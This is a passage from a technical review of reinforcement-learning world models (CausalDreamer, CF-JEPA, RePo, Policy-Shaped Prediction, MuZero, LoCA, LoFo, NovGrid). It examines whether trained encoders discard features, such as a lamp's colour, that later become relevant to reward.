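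Even then, the encoder may not have kept the colour. CF-JEPA has no decoder, and its prediction loss favours features that are easy to predict. Suppose the latent state records green as +1 and red as −1. If the lamp's colour is as random as a coin flip, the best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1 on every trial. A rectangle that moves at a constant speed adds almost no error, so the encoder can lower the loss by using its 64 numbers for rectangles instead. It would be more likely to keep the colour of a lamp that rarely changed.

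The table shows what different changes would require. It is based on the two models' designs, because neither group of researchers tested a change to which features matter.

| Change | CausalDreamer | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp affects the reward (rules B and C) | New reward head | Reward predictor that reads both parts, or a new encoder if the colour is missing |
| The lamp affects the reward, and the agent has always been able to switch it | New reward head | Reward predictor on the controllable part, if the colour is there |
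| A red lamp now locks the right door | New dynamics model and reward head | New dynamics model that lets the lamp affect the controllable part, plus a new encoder if the colour is missing |
| The lamp is new, and the encoder doesn't register its colour | New tokenizer, then retraining of the later parts | New encoder and dynamics model |

Whether CF-JEPA keeps the lamp's colour depends largely on whether the agent controls the lamp. If it does, switching the lamp changes the image in a way that helps to identify the action, so training with the inverse-dynamics loss favours keeping the colour. But if the movement of the robot's arm already reveals the action, the encoder can minimise that loss without the colour.

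Replacing only the reward predictor is not enough for the locked door. It works only if all tasks share the same underlying dynamics, which Tamassia and colleagues assume for their own method. A lamp that changes what an action does violates that assumption, even if the reward for getting through each door stays the same.

Much of CausalDreamer's flexibility comes from letting the dynamics model's reward head read all four groups of features, which Jha and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest restricting the head to the reward-relevant groups so that the whole model respects the sorting. The head could then use the lamp only if information about it had leaked into those groups. If none had, an engineer would have to let the head read all four groups again, or redo the sorting and then retrain the dynamics model. The original training took 72 GPU-hours for the sorting and 140 for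 the dynamics model, though an update for one task might take less. The tokenizer could stay as it was, because it would still encode the lamp's colour.

### The cost of keeping everything

The argument for deleting features is that they use up capacity. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, save that capacity by training a model to predict only how the outcomes of actions differ. They simulate every candidate action from the same starting state with the same random events, then subtract the average outcome, which cancels whatever the actions have in common. In simulated control tasks with 64 added distractor variables, this model ranked actions better than models that predict complete futures, including for rewards not used in training.

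The lamp's next colour would cancel out in this way, since it doesn't depend on the door. But the version that Chen and colleagues tested can handle a new reward only if that reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Rule B can't be written as a sum of door and lamp terms, as the Denoised MDP showed, so the designer would have to anticipate that the combination might matter and include "right door under a green lamp" as a separate feature.

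The cancellation also suggests that a planner can safely use distractor features if its model is accurate. In CF-JEPA, the predicted uncontrollable part is the same for every action. Including it in a squared distance from the goal would increase that distance by the same amount for every plan, so their ranking would not change. CausalDreamer lacks this protection because its dynamics model lets actions influence all four groups. An error in the predicted background could then make one action look better than another.

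CausalDreamer's experiments show little sign of such harm. With a new background, its score went from 0.172 to 0.175 on one task and from 0.237 to 0.316 on the other. However, the new backgrounds differed only in colour, which is an easier test than moving video, and the original scores were so low that they could not have fallen much.

A retrained head that reads every feature is also more likely to pick up coincidental correlations with reward, so it would need the same check on held-out trials as a predictor that reads TIA's distractor state. A linear reward predictor with 4,096 inputs can usually fit 100 rewards exactly, even if they are random. Restricting the head to two groups would halve the inputs, which would help only slightly.

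CausalDreamer uses much more computation than CF-JEPA. Its planner predicts 4,096 numbers per frame, while CF-JEPA's predicts 128. Each CF-JEPA model trained in under eight hours on a single GPU, while Hansen and Wang's finished model took 58 GPU-days, and Jha and colleagues then added 212 GPU-hours. The totals aren't directly comparable, because CausalDreamer covers 200 tasks and CF-JEPA needs a new model for each task.

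Some of this burden may be unavoidable for an agent that has to be ready for any reward. Rakelly and colleagues proved that an encoder is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state if it keeps all the information that helps to predict future states. They conjecture that no smaller representation would work for every task. But such an encoder may still discard random noise that is independent from one step to the next, such as the lamp's colour. The theorem doesn't cover rule B, because that rule's reward depends on the lamp and the action together.

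In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) call for both sides of this trade-off. Their ten goals for agents that never stop learning include acquiring knowledge before any reward makes it useful and working within fixed limits on storage and computation. They also argue that an agent should be able to look for different information when a previously irrelevant distinction becomes essential. CausalDreamer always encodes the whole frame, so its planner has the information available, but the agent gets no signal that the lamp deserves attention.

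A model that keeps every feature is still limited to what its tokenizer records. Hansen and Wang found that their tokenizer sometimes reconstructed an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, while placing the agent and the goal correctly. Its reconstruction quality fell from 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks to 17.3 on ten unseen ones, a roughly 120-fold increase in squared error. Sorting the tokenizer's output can't recover a feature that the tokenizer has lost. A general-purpose tokenizer trained on far more varied video scored about 36.5 decibels on both familiar and unseen tasks, so it might be a better choice for a designer who expects new features to appear.

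Fine-tuning can repair the tokenizer without improving the agent's decisions. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the whole model on 50 recordings per unseen task, reconstruction quality rose above 34 decibels regardless of what the agent did in the recordings. However, the average task score rose from 0.276 to 0.362 with recordings of human play and fell to 0.163 with recordings in which the agent took no action.

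## RePo and Policy-Shaped Prediction: filters shaped by the current task and policy

CausalDreamer keeps every feature that its tokenizer records. RePo and Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP) instead fit the world model closely to the agent's current reward or behaviour. This can create a loop in which the filter limits what the policy can respond to, the policy determines what experience the agent collects, and that experience trains the filter. If nothing breaks the loop, an agent that has learned to ignore a lamp could keep ignoring it after the lamp starts to affect the reward.

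### RePo: predicting reward from as little of the image as possible

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, removed Dreamer's decoder and trained the latent state to predict reward under a limit on what it stores:

maximise Σ ln q(r | z), with Σ KL( p(z′ | z, a, image) ‖ q(z′ | z, a) ) at most ε

The first sum is the log-probability that the model gives to the rewards the agent received. The second is the storage penalty from TIA and Denoised MDPs. A television in the background changes unpredictably, so storing its picture would use up the limit on every frame without improving the reward prediction. A multiplier β sets the penalty for each nat stored. During training, β rises while the KL term exceeds ε and falls otherwise.

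The lamp is as unpredictable as the television, and under rule A it is equally useless. Under rule B it is still unpredictable, but Zhu and colleagues argue that their objective removes only the unpredictable information that doesn't help to predict reward. The lamp example supports this if β is small. For an agent that always goes right, storing the colour takes 0.69 nats per trial and improves the reward prediction by 0.125 nats (if that prediction has a variance of 1, as in TIA), so storing it improves the objective when β is below 0.18. In the experiments β started at 0.0001 or less, and it rises only when other information fills the limit. The lamp task alone would never fill a limit of 3 nats per step.

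Under rule C, an agent that tries the left door on 5% of trials gains 0.025 nats by storing the colour, so storing it is worthwhile only if β is below 0.036. An agent that never tries the left door gains nothing from storing it.

Zhu and colleagues tested RePo on six control tasks with greyscale videos behind the robot. It learned faster and reached higher returns than Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDPs and DBC. They also trained a wheeled robot to cross a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none, though each method had only two training runs. A decoder trained afterwards on RePo's latent states could reproduce the simulated robot but little of the background.

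RePo did less well in an outside comparison. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* reports scores after 100,000 training steps on two robot-arm tasks that Zhu and colleagues had introduced. RePo scored 83 against TIA's 274 on lifting a cube, and 92 against DreamerV3's 138 on turning a tap. The paper attributes RePo's weakness to its sensitivity to hyperparameters, and Zhu and colleagues' tests confirm that performance depends heavily on ε.

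In one RePo test, the background included a scoreboard showing the total reward a walking robot had earned so far in the episode. RePo's latent state left the score out, and the average return hardly changed (873 with the scoreboard, 869 without). The robot's movements already predict its reward, so the scoreboard adds little. A newly relevant feature could be left out in the same way if it duplicated something the model already used. The lamp under rule B doesn't have this problem, because nothing else in the image predicts the right door's reward.

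### Adapting the encoder without rewards

RePo compresses an image in two steps. The encoder turns it into 1,024 numbers, and a second network combines these with the model's memory to produce the latent state. If an agent trained with a plain background later sees a moving one, the encoder's output can fall outside the range the second network learned to handle.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the encoder and freeze everything else. One loss pushes the encodings of new images into the range that the training images produced. It doesn't require each encoding to occur as often as it did in training, because an agent with a poor encoder reaches only some of the usual situations. A second loss uses ten recordings of the same action sequences in both environments, and trains the new encoder to match the old encoding for each pair of images. With both losses, the agent regained nearly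 all its performance on three control tasks within 50,000 steps, but neither loss was enough alone.

Neither loss uses rewards, so this procedure can't make the agent attend to the lamp again under rule B or C. The images look the same as before the change, and their encodings are already in the right range. The procedure could even make matters worse, because if paired images showed different lamp colours, the second loss would train the encoder to give red and green the same encoding.

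Some trace of the lamp may survive in the 1,024 numbers, because RePo's limit applies only to the latent state. One could train a new reward predictor to detect it there, as one could with TIA's distractor state. But the policy could use the lamp only after more training on the ordinary objective, which includes reward. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures only task-relevant information. They suggest training it to predict several rewards at once and leave continual learning as an open question.

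### Policy-Shaped Prediction: weighting pixels by the policy's response

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, kept DreamerV3's decoder but changed how much each pixel counts in the image error. PSP calculates the weights in four steps:

1. It adds up the numbers that make up the policy's action and calculates how strongly this sum responds to a small change in each pixel.
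2. A pretrained segmentation model divides the image into objects, and every pixel in an object gets the object's average response.
3. PSP rescales these values so that they average 1 over the image.
4. The final weight is 0.9 times the rescaled value plus 0.1.

The last step leaves every pixel with a weight of at least 0.1. The first step misses any feature that raises one part of the action and lowers another by the same amount.

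PSP also deals with distractors that the agent causes, such as its own shadow. It trains a small network to predict the previous action from the encoder's output, and trains the encoder to make those predictions fail. The encoder doesn't need to extract the action from the image because the model already receives it directly.

To test this, Hutson and colleagues built a "reafferent" environment with 2,500 backgrounds of coloured squares. The time step and the agent's last action determine which background appears, so a model can learn to predict it perfectly, but doing so is useless. The table gives average returns over three runs. It includes DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images.

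| Background and task | DreamerV3 | DreamerPro | TIA | Denoised MDP | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reafferent, Cheetah Run | 158 | 40 | 200 | 7 | 383 |
| Reafferent, Hopper Stand | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 129 |
| Video, Cheetah Run | 244 | 179 | 549 | 397 | 409 |
| Video, Hopper Stand | 174 | 562 | 201 | 13 | 418 |
| Plain, Cheetah Run | 521 | 908 | 774 | 763 | 712 |
| Plain, Hopper Stand | 867 | 890 | 298 | 898 | 866 |

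PSP's clearest advantage is on the reafferent backgrounds, although only one of its three Hopper runs there succeeded. With ordinary video backgrounds, TIA did better than PSP on one task and DreamerPro did better on the other. DrQ-v2, an agent without a world model, beat PSP on both reafferent tasks (565 and 210). DrQ-v2's encoder learns from value estimates and doesn't have to reconstruct the background.

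The policy weighting accounts for only part of PSP's gain. On the reafferent Cheetah task, adding only the network that predicts actions raised DreamerV3's return from 158 to 324. Adding only the policy weighting, without segmentation, raised it to 379 but lowered the return on plain backgrounds from 521 to 418.

### How PSP would treat the lamp

PSP would filter nothing in the lamp task as it stands. A policy that always goes right doesn't respond to any pixels, and when every response is 0, PSP gives all pixels a weight of 1. If the agent instead controlled a robot that had to walk to the door on the right, the policy would respond to the robot's body but not to the lamp, and the lamp's pixels would get a weight of 0.1.

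That may still be enough to keep the colour. Losing it adds 0.5 per lamp pixel to PSP's squared error, or 0.05 after weighting. With a penalty of 1 per nat stored, keeping the colour would lower the total loss for any lamp of at least 14 pixels. At full weight, two pixels would be enough. This assumes that the model has spare capacity.

If the colour does survive, the agent can adapt to rule B quickly. PSP doesn't weight the reward loss, so the reward predictor learns that the right door gives 0 under red. It still predicts 0.4 for the left door, so a policy trained on these predictions switches to the left door under red. Because the policy now responds to the lamp, the lamp's weight rises, and the same feedback loop that had kept the lamp out of the model helps to keep it in. If the body covers 400 pixels and the lamp 64, and the policy responds equally to all of them, each pixel gets a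 weight of about 8, which is 80 times the lamp's old weight.

The action-predicting network could work against this. Once the agent uses the lamp, a colour that lasts for many steps reveals the previous action, which pushes the encoder to drop the colour. However, the robot's pose also reveals the previous action, and PSP agents still learn to run, so the effect may be small.

Under rule C, the reward predictor learns nothing new until the agent tries the left door. After that, a PSP agent that has kept the colour only needs to correct its reward predictions, but a RePo agent must first get the colour back into its latent state.

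Hutson and colleagues tested one change of task by switching the reward from running to standing after a million steps, leaving the reafferent background in place. The agent adapted quickly, but running already depends on the posture that standing requires, so no ignored feature became relevant. They say it isn't yet clear how well PSP will adapt when the reward structure or the important features change over time.

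*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) does test a colour that becomes relevant, but it adds noise to a model's predictions rather than using a learned filter. In its grid world, a colour bit is irrelevant to the first task, but in the second it determines which of two goals is the right one, and the other becomes a hazard that ends the episode. Errors in predicting the colour are harmless in the first task, but the ranking of models with the same total error reverses when the task changes. Weights that suit one task can therefore make a model accurate about the wrong features in the next.

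### Exploring in the filtered space

Since rule C leaves the always-right agent's rewards unchanged, the agent needs some reason to try the left door. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, reward an agent for reaching states that differ from its usual experience. Their method, TEB, measures the difference with a form of the bisimulation metric:

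Φ = |r̂ − r̄| + γ W(ẑ′, z̄′)

bonus = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here r̂ and ẑ′ are the predicted reward and next latent state, and r̄ and z̄′ are their averages over a training batch. When TEB works from images, both predictions start from the encoder's output, so TEB measures novelty in the filtered space. If the encoder represents red and green identically, both colours get the same bonus. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) has the same limitation, because its bonus depends on the distance to the nearest stored latent states.

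On six robot-arm tasks with camera images and sparse rewards, TEB generally had the highest success rates. In one pushing task it reached 98%, compared with 65% for the next best method. The most direct test of exploration used mazes without rewards. TEB covered 87% of one maze in 100,000 steps, and the next best method covered 71%. But in the mazes the agent received its exact coordinates, and Liang and colleagues left out the loss that trains the encoder. The maze results therefore don't show how well the bonus works after a filter has removed information.

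TEB also changes the metric so that distances don't collapse to 0 when rewards are constant. It compares random samples from a predicted bell curve of rewards, and two samples nearly always differ. This doesn't help distinguish the lamp's colours, because two green trials differ by as much, on average, as a green trial and a red one.

The bonus doesn't favour the left door either. If Φ depends only on the state, as Liang and colleagues assume in their proof, both doors earn the same bonus. The same was true of the extra reward for surprise in DBC. In the formula, however, Φ also depends on the chosen action, through the predicted reward. Suppose an agent goes left on 5% of trials, so r̄ is 0.97. Then Φ is 0.03 for the right door and 0.57 for the left. The bonus subtracts the current Φ, so going left would earn 0.54 less.

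Random exploration also becomes less useful over time. The noise that TEB adds to its actions shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.1 over the first 500,000 steps. If positive actions mean right and negative actions mean left, an agent aiming for +1 would go left only if the noise shifted its action by more than ten standard deviations.

The agent rarely goes left, and this is a bigger obstacle here than the filter. It can count its own actions without knowing the lamp's colour, so a bonus for actions it hasn't tried recently would be enough to produce the data it needs under rule C. Measuring novelty in the raw images wouldn't help, because the agent sees both colours all the time.

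Under rule B, TEB's other losses can make its encoder represent the lamp again without a bonus, because errors in predicting rewards and values both train the encoder and there is no penalty on stored information. TEB's replay buffer holds 200,000 steps, a fifth of DBC's. By the same calculation as for DBC, the agent would start going left under red after about 120,000 new trials, instead of 600,000, if the encoder has recovered the colour by then.

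### Does the loop preserve the filter?

None of these three studies tested what happens when a feature that a trained filter has dropped starts to matter, so the conclusions about the lamp are inferred from the methods' equations. Hutson and colleagues gave every pixel a minimum weight partly because an agent can otherwise get stuck in a loop where a bad policy and a bad world model keep each other from improving. In their tests, agents with the minimum weight improved faster early in training, which is some evidence for the loop.

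*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested a feature much like the lamp. Each image contained a small patch that was bright or dark at random, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if its action matched the patch. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with different objectives and checked whether a simple readout could recover the patch's value. When the encoder was trained to predict the next latent state without using rewards, the readout was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Adding reward prediction raised this to 100%. Without rewards, the readout still failed when the latent state had 1,024 dimensions, so lack of capacity wasn't the cause.

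Another objective required the encoder to identify the agent's action from consecutive images. The encoder dropped the patch (52%) when the agent acted at random, but could keep it when the agent's actions depended on the patch. This is a simple form of the loop, because a filter trained on an agent's actions preserves what the agent already uses. TaskSense learns its mask from a similar objective, and Islam and Huber acknowledge that it may focus on the wrong features when the cues that reveal actions differ from those that matter for long-term reward.

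Pendharkar's results also support the reply that reward can break the loop, since the readout reached 77% even when only 2% of the training steps included a reward. But those encoders started from scratch and had never learned to ignore the patch. The other 98% of their steps also had no reward, whereas an agent that has just moved to rule B has a buffer full of old rewards that contradict the new rule. If 2% of the stored trials are new, using the lamp improves the average reward prediction by only 0.00005 nats, compared with 0.125 nats when all of them are new.

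The agents in Pendharkar's main tests also chose their actions at random, so their data covered every combination of action and patch. An agent that always goes right under rule C only gets data on combinations that include going right.

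## The LoCA tests: world models after a change of reward

Unlike most of the experiments so far, the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) tests change a trained agent's reward and measure how well it adapts. The feature that matters in these tests is the agent's position, which it already used before the change. Several well-known world models still failed to adapt, so an agent can fail after a rule change even if its encoder has dropped nothing.

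### How the test works

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, based the test on neuroscience experiments that check whether people and animals plan with a mental model. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, far apart. Around T1 is a small one-way zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

- **Phase 1.** T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent starts its episodes all over the environment and trains until it has learned to head for T1.
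- **Phase 2.** T1 now gives 1, and T2 still gives 2. The agent starts every episode inside the one-way zone, so it experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
- **Phase 3.** The rewards stay the same, and the agent again starts all over the environment.

By the end of phase 2, the agent has seen that T1 gives 1, and it learned in phase 1 that T2 gives 2 and how to get there. An agent with a good world model should therefore head for T2 as soon as phase 3 begins.

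During phase 3, the researchers regularly pause training, start the agent about midway between the goals, and record the fraction *f* of test episodes in which it reaches T2 in time. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

LoCA regret = sum over tests of (1 − f) × (training steps between tests)

An agent that reaches T2 in half the test episodes for the first 10,000 steps, and in all of them afterwards, has a regret of 5,000. An ideal agent has a regret of 0.

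In a small grid world, van Seijen and colleagues tested an agent that learned a complete table of transitions and rewards and replanned from it at every step. Its regret was 0, and stayed at 0 when they added an irrelevant random variable that multiplied the number of states by five. An agent can therefore adapt at once without filtering out distractors if it has had time to learn a complete model and replans for every state. Distractors do slow adaptation when planning is weaker. An agent that updated only the value of its current state had a regret of 1,720, which rose to 15,670 when an irrelevant variable multiplied the number of states by ten.

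### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero, known for its play in Go, chess and Atari games, chooses actions by searching through the futures its learned model predicts. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, where the car had to be almost stationary. They compared MuZero with Sarsa(λ), which learns action values without a model.

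| Method | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| MuZero, little search noise (0.1) | 20,860 | 5,930 |
| MuZero, medium search noise (0.2) | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| MuZero, more search noise (0.4) | 19,420 | 4,350 |

The noise makes MuZero's search try actions that its policy would rarely choose. At its best setting, MuZero's LoCA regret was less than a third of Sarsa(λ)'s, but still well above 0 on a simple task. PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, couldn't solve this task, so it has no score.

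Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that MuZero's predictions depend too much on its past behaviour. In the grid world, a model that predicted one step ahead had a regret of 1,680. A model that predicted two steps ahead from the first action alone had a regret of 24,870, because its predictions held only if the agent kept behaving as before.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point to another cause. MuZero trains its value estimates partly on older estimates saved in the replay buffer. During phase 2, the saved estimates for states outside the zone still reflect a reward of 4 at T1, so MuZero's values for those states don't change. MuZero's reanalyse procedure, which repeats the search on old episodes with the latest network, should reduce this problem.

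### Value equivalence

MuZero also filters by task. It has no decoder, and it trains its model to predict only rewards, values and the actions that its search prefers. The principle behind this design is value equivalence. For a policy and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, the *k*-step Bellman update is

expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ)

Here r₀ to rₖ₋₁ are the rewards for the next *k* steps, sₖ is the state the agent then reaches, and γ is the discount factor. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if it gives the same updates as the real environment for all of them. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect these updates.

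A model without the lamp therefore meets this standard for any fixed sequence of doors under rule A, but not under rule B.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the models' predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the true rewards. Even for the agents' own policies, the errors grew with the length of the prediction. They were also larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

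He and colleagues then tested whether the models could support planning from scratch. They removed the learned policy's guidance from the search and replaced the learned values with random play inside the model. The search partly worked on Cart Pole, but much less well than with the true environment. It failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. MuZero's policy normally hides this weakness by steering the search towards actions that the model predicts well.

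This is a problem under rule C, where the change affects only the door that the agent avoids. The model is likely to be least accurate about that door, and the policy steers the search away from it. But a lack of data can cause these errors, so they don't show that the encoder has dropped a feature.

### DreamerV2 and PlaNet on Reacher

Wan and colleagues replaced the regret with a simpler criterion because an agent sees the whole environment in phase 3 and can therefore relearn quickly for reasons unrelated to its world model. They measured returns in every phase and called an agent adaptive if it came close to the best possible return in both phase 1 and phase 2.

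The researchers tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on images of a two-jointed arm with two targets. In one version of the test, the agents kept their whole replay buffer. In the other, the researchers emptied the buffer at each change of phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. Both agents failed in phase 2 in both versions, but maps of their predicted rewards showed different causes.

With the full buffer, the models overestimated the reward at T1 because they were still training on old data. The agents also did badly in phase 3, and DreamerV2 stayed with the wrong target even after much longer training. With the emptied buffer, the models predicted the reward at T1 correctly but were wrong about the rest of the environment. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained only on new data loses what it learned before.

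*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports later tests with a large buffer, in which DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1. An equal mix of old rewards of 4 and new rewards of 1 would average 2.5. As in the lamp example, the agent keeps its old preference until enough of the data is new. More than two thirds of the training examples from T1 must be new to bring the prediction below T2's reward of 2.

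### Forgetting only nearby data

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues address this problem with a replay buffer called LoFo, short for local forgetting. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest data when it is full. When the neighbourhood of a new observation holds a set number of examples, LoFo deletes the oldest of them. New data about T1 therefore replace old data about T1 and leave the data about T2 intact.

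The researchers defined neighbourhoods using a separate network, trained on random behaviour to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so for these agents LoFo keeps the old images but stops using their outdated rewards.

With LoFo, both agents came close to the best possible return in phase 2. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, and its predicted reward at T2 remained correct. LoFo also worked when the targets moved between episodes and differed only in colour, although those colours had mattered from the start.

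Further comparisons, using a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q, help to explain why LoFo works:

- An ordinary buffer of the same size as LoFo's failed in a grid world, so the benefit doesn't come from storing less data.
- A buffer that kept a uniform sample of all past experience failed on Mountain Car, so keeping some old data from everywhere isn't enough.
- LoFo with a hand-written distance did about as well on Mountain Car as LoFo with the learned one, so the learned distance wasn't holding it back.

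In the grid world, an agent with a buffer that kept all 1.8 million steps briefly came close to the best return, then got worse. The buffer never deleted anything, so deletion can't explain this. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) suggest a more likely cause is that random training batches mostly contain the most common data. By the end of phase 2, five sixths of the stored steps came from the small zone around T1.

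LoFo would speed up adaptation to the lamp. Red and green can follow each other after a single action, so LoFo would probably treat them as neighbours. If it kept ten examples per neighbourhood, as it did on Reacher, ten new trials would replace all the old ones, whereas a DBC agent would need more than 600,000. But LoFo compares only states, not actions, so if the agent always went right, those ten trials would also delete every example of the left door. The model could then forget that the left door gives a reward of 0.4. Keeping separate examples for each action would prevent this.

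### Partial models

Alver and colleagues divide the model itself. Their method groups states with similar rewards, which in the LoCA tests produces three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit its state's group, the agent deletes that group's old data and updates only the part of the model that covers the group.

They built two versions. The simple version trains a complete model, including an encoder, for each group, and took three times as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. The scalable version shares one encoder and gives each group its own reward head, which adds almost no memory or time. After a change, it freezes everything in the model except the affected head.

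With deep Dyna-Q, both versions adapted much faster than LoFo, and the scalable version also did so with PlaNet and Dreamer. The ranking was similar when the researchers added random noise to the rewards and made the zone around T1 slippery.

The scalable version adapted with a frozen encoder and a retrained reward head, so its latent state must already have contained what the agent needed. This is the best evidence that the encoder wasn't the problem in these tests.

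For the lamp, freezing the encoder could be a mistake. Under rule B, the first red trial gives a reward of 0 where the agent has always received 1, which could trigger the classifier immediately. But if the encoder has merged red and green, retraining the reward head can't separate them. The simple version might recover, because it keeps training the affected model's encoder. Under rule C, neither version would react until the agent tried the left door.

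### Tests of newer world models

No one appears to have published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or later world models. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) tested whether DreamerV3 benefits from forgetting old data, but they halved the strength of a walking robot's motors rather than changing its reward. They compared training on the full history with training on the latest 10,000 steps.

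| Change | Average return, full history | Average return, latest 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 |
| Motors alternate between weak and normal | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Forgetting helped after a large permanent change and hurt otherwise. Giving less weight to data that the current model predicted badly made little difference after the permanent change (163), so prediction error alone didn't identify the outdated data. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that found the permanent change within three episodes in all five runs, but their rule for responding to it chose the better strategy in only three. The robot received numerical measurements instead of images, so the study provides little evidence about visual features that an encoder might drop.

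*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent based on DreamerV3 that monitors its errors in predicting how the environment changes. When these errors indicate a shift, the agent discards old data and keeps its encoder. Rule B changes only the reward, so this method wouldn't detect it.

An agent can also fail even when its world model is still accurate. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3-style agents on a series of tasks without deleting any data. The world models still distinguished good outcomes from bad ones on the old tasks, but the policies no longer performed those tasks. With the world model frozen, ordinary training in imagination didn't restore a lost skill in any of three runs. Training the policy to imitate the best imagined sequences restored it in all three, without any new experience.

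Meinert and colleagues caution that LoCA covers only a narrow, local change of reward. Passing it doesn't show that an agent can revise whatever part of its knowledge has become outdated.

### How to separate the causes

Suppose T1 still gave 4 under a green lamp but only 1 under a red one, with both colours equally likely. A model that ignored the lamp would predict the average, 2.5, as DreamerV2 did at T1 when it was training on old data. In both cases, every prediction on new visits is wrong by 1.5, so the mean squared error is 2.25.

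The errors differ in direction. With outdated data, T1 always gives 1.5 less than predicted, so the average error is −1.5. With the missing lamp, T1 gives 1.5 more under green and 1.5 less under red, so the average error is 0. An average of 0 could also mean that the reward has become random, so telling these two cases apart requires a further test.

An experiment could add the lamp to the Reacher task, with a new random colour in each episode and no effect on reward in phase 1. The researchers would train ordinary DreamerV3 agents and agents with a filter, such as TIA. They would then change the reward at T1 to 1 for half the agents of each type and make it depend on the lamp for the other half.

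After the change, they would collect new episodes that cover both targets and both colours equally. This removes outdated rewards, forgetting and poor exploration as explanations. They would then train two new reward predictors on these episodes, one using the agent's frozen latent state and the other learning its own encoder from the images. Their errors on further episodes would point to the cause:

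| Cause of the agent's failure | Predictor using the frozen latent state | Predictor with a new encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or forgotten rewards | Learns the new rewards | Learns the new rewards |
| The encoder dropped the lamp | Squared error at T1 stays near 2.25 | Learns the new rewards |
| The reward became random | Squared error at T1 stays near 2.25 | Squared error at T1 stays near 2.25 |

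The frozen encoder should come from the end of phase 1, because later training on a narrow set of data could damage it. Repeating the test with the encoder from the end of phase 2 would show whether that training damaged it.

If the predictor that uses the frozen latent state succeeds, the researchers could install it in the agent and retrain the policy. If the agent still fails, they should check whether the lamp's colour is still present in imagined sequences, since a Dreamer policy learns from those. An encoder can capture the colour in every image while the dynamics model loses it after a few predicted steps. If the colour is still present, the remaining possible cause is the policy's own training, as in Nijjer's experiment.

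## NovGrid: when the colour of a key starts to matter

The LoCA tests changed the reward at a place the agent already knew. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a test environment that instead changes how objects work. In one change, a yellow key stops opening a door and a blue key starts to open it. The published results suggest that the agent could already tell the two keys apart, so colour was probably not a feature it had ignored.

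### The key change

NovGrid extends MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where an agent moves from square to square, picks up objects and opens doors. The researcher chooses an episode, and from then on NovGrid loads an altered version of the world without notifying the agent. NovGrid includes 11 ready-made changes. Some lengthen the best solution, for example by requiring two keys instead of one. Others shorten it, for example by making lava safe to walk on. DoorKeyChange, which swaps the keys, leaves the length about the same.

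The agent's goal lies behind a locked door, and only one of the two keys opens it. The rule change alters the effect of using each key but not the reward for reaching the goal, so the task is closer to the locked-door version of the lamp example than to rule B, which changes only the payoffs.

Balloch and colleagues tested PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy without a world model, on a 6-by-6 grid. After 500,000 training steps they swapped the keys. Without further learning, the agent's average reward fell to 0.053, barely above the 0 for random actions. One episode of learning raised it to 0.22. After about 300,000 more steps it levelled off at 0.8, below its average before the swap.

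### Had the agent ignored colour?

The steep fall shows that the PPO agent distinguished the keys, either by colour or by position. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would pick up the right one about half the time both before and after the swap.

If the keys' positions vary between episodes, colour is the only reliable difference between them, so it was relevant from the start and the swap only changed which colour was correct. If the keys always lie in the same two places, the agent can learn to fetch the key from one place and later from the other without using colour. Colour does not go from irrelevant to relevant in either case. Balloch and colleagues did not test what the agent's network had encoded.

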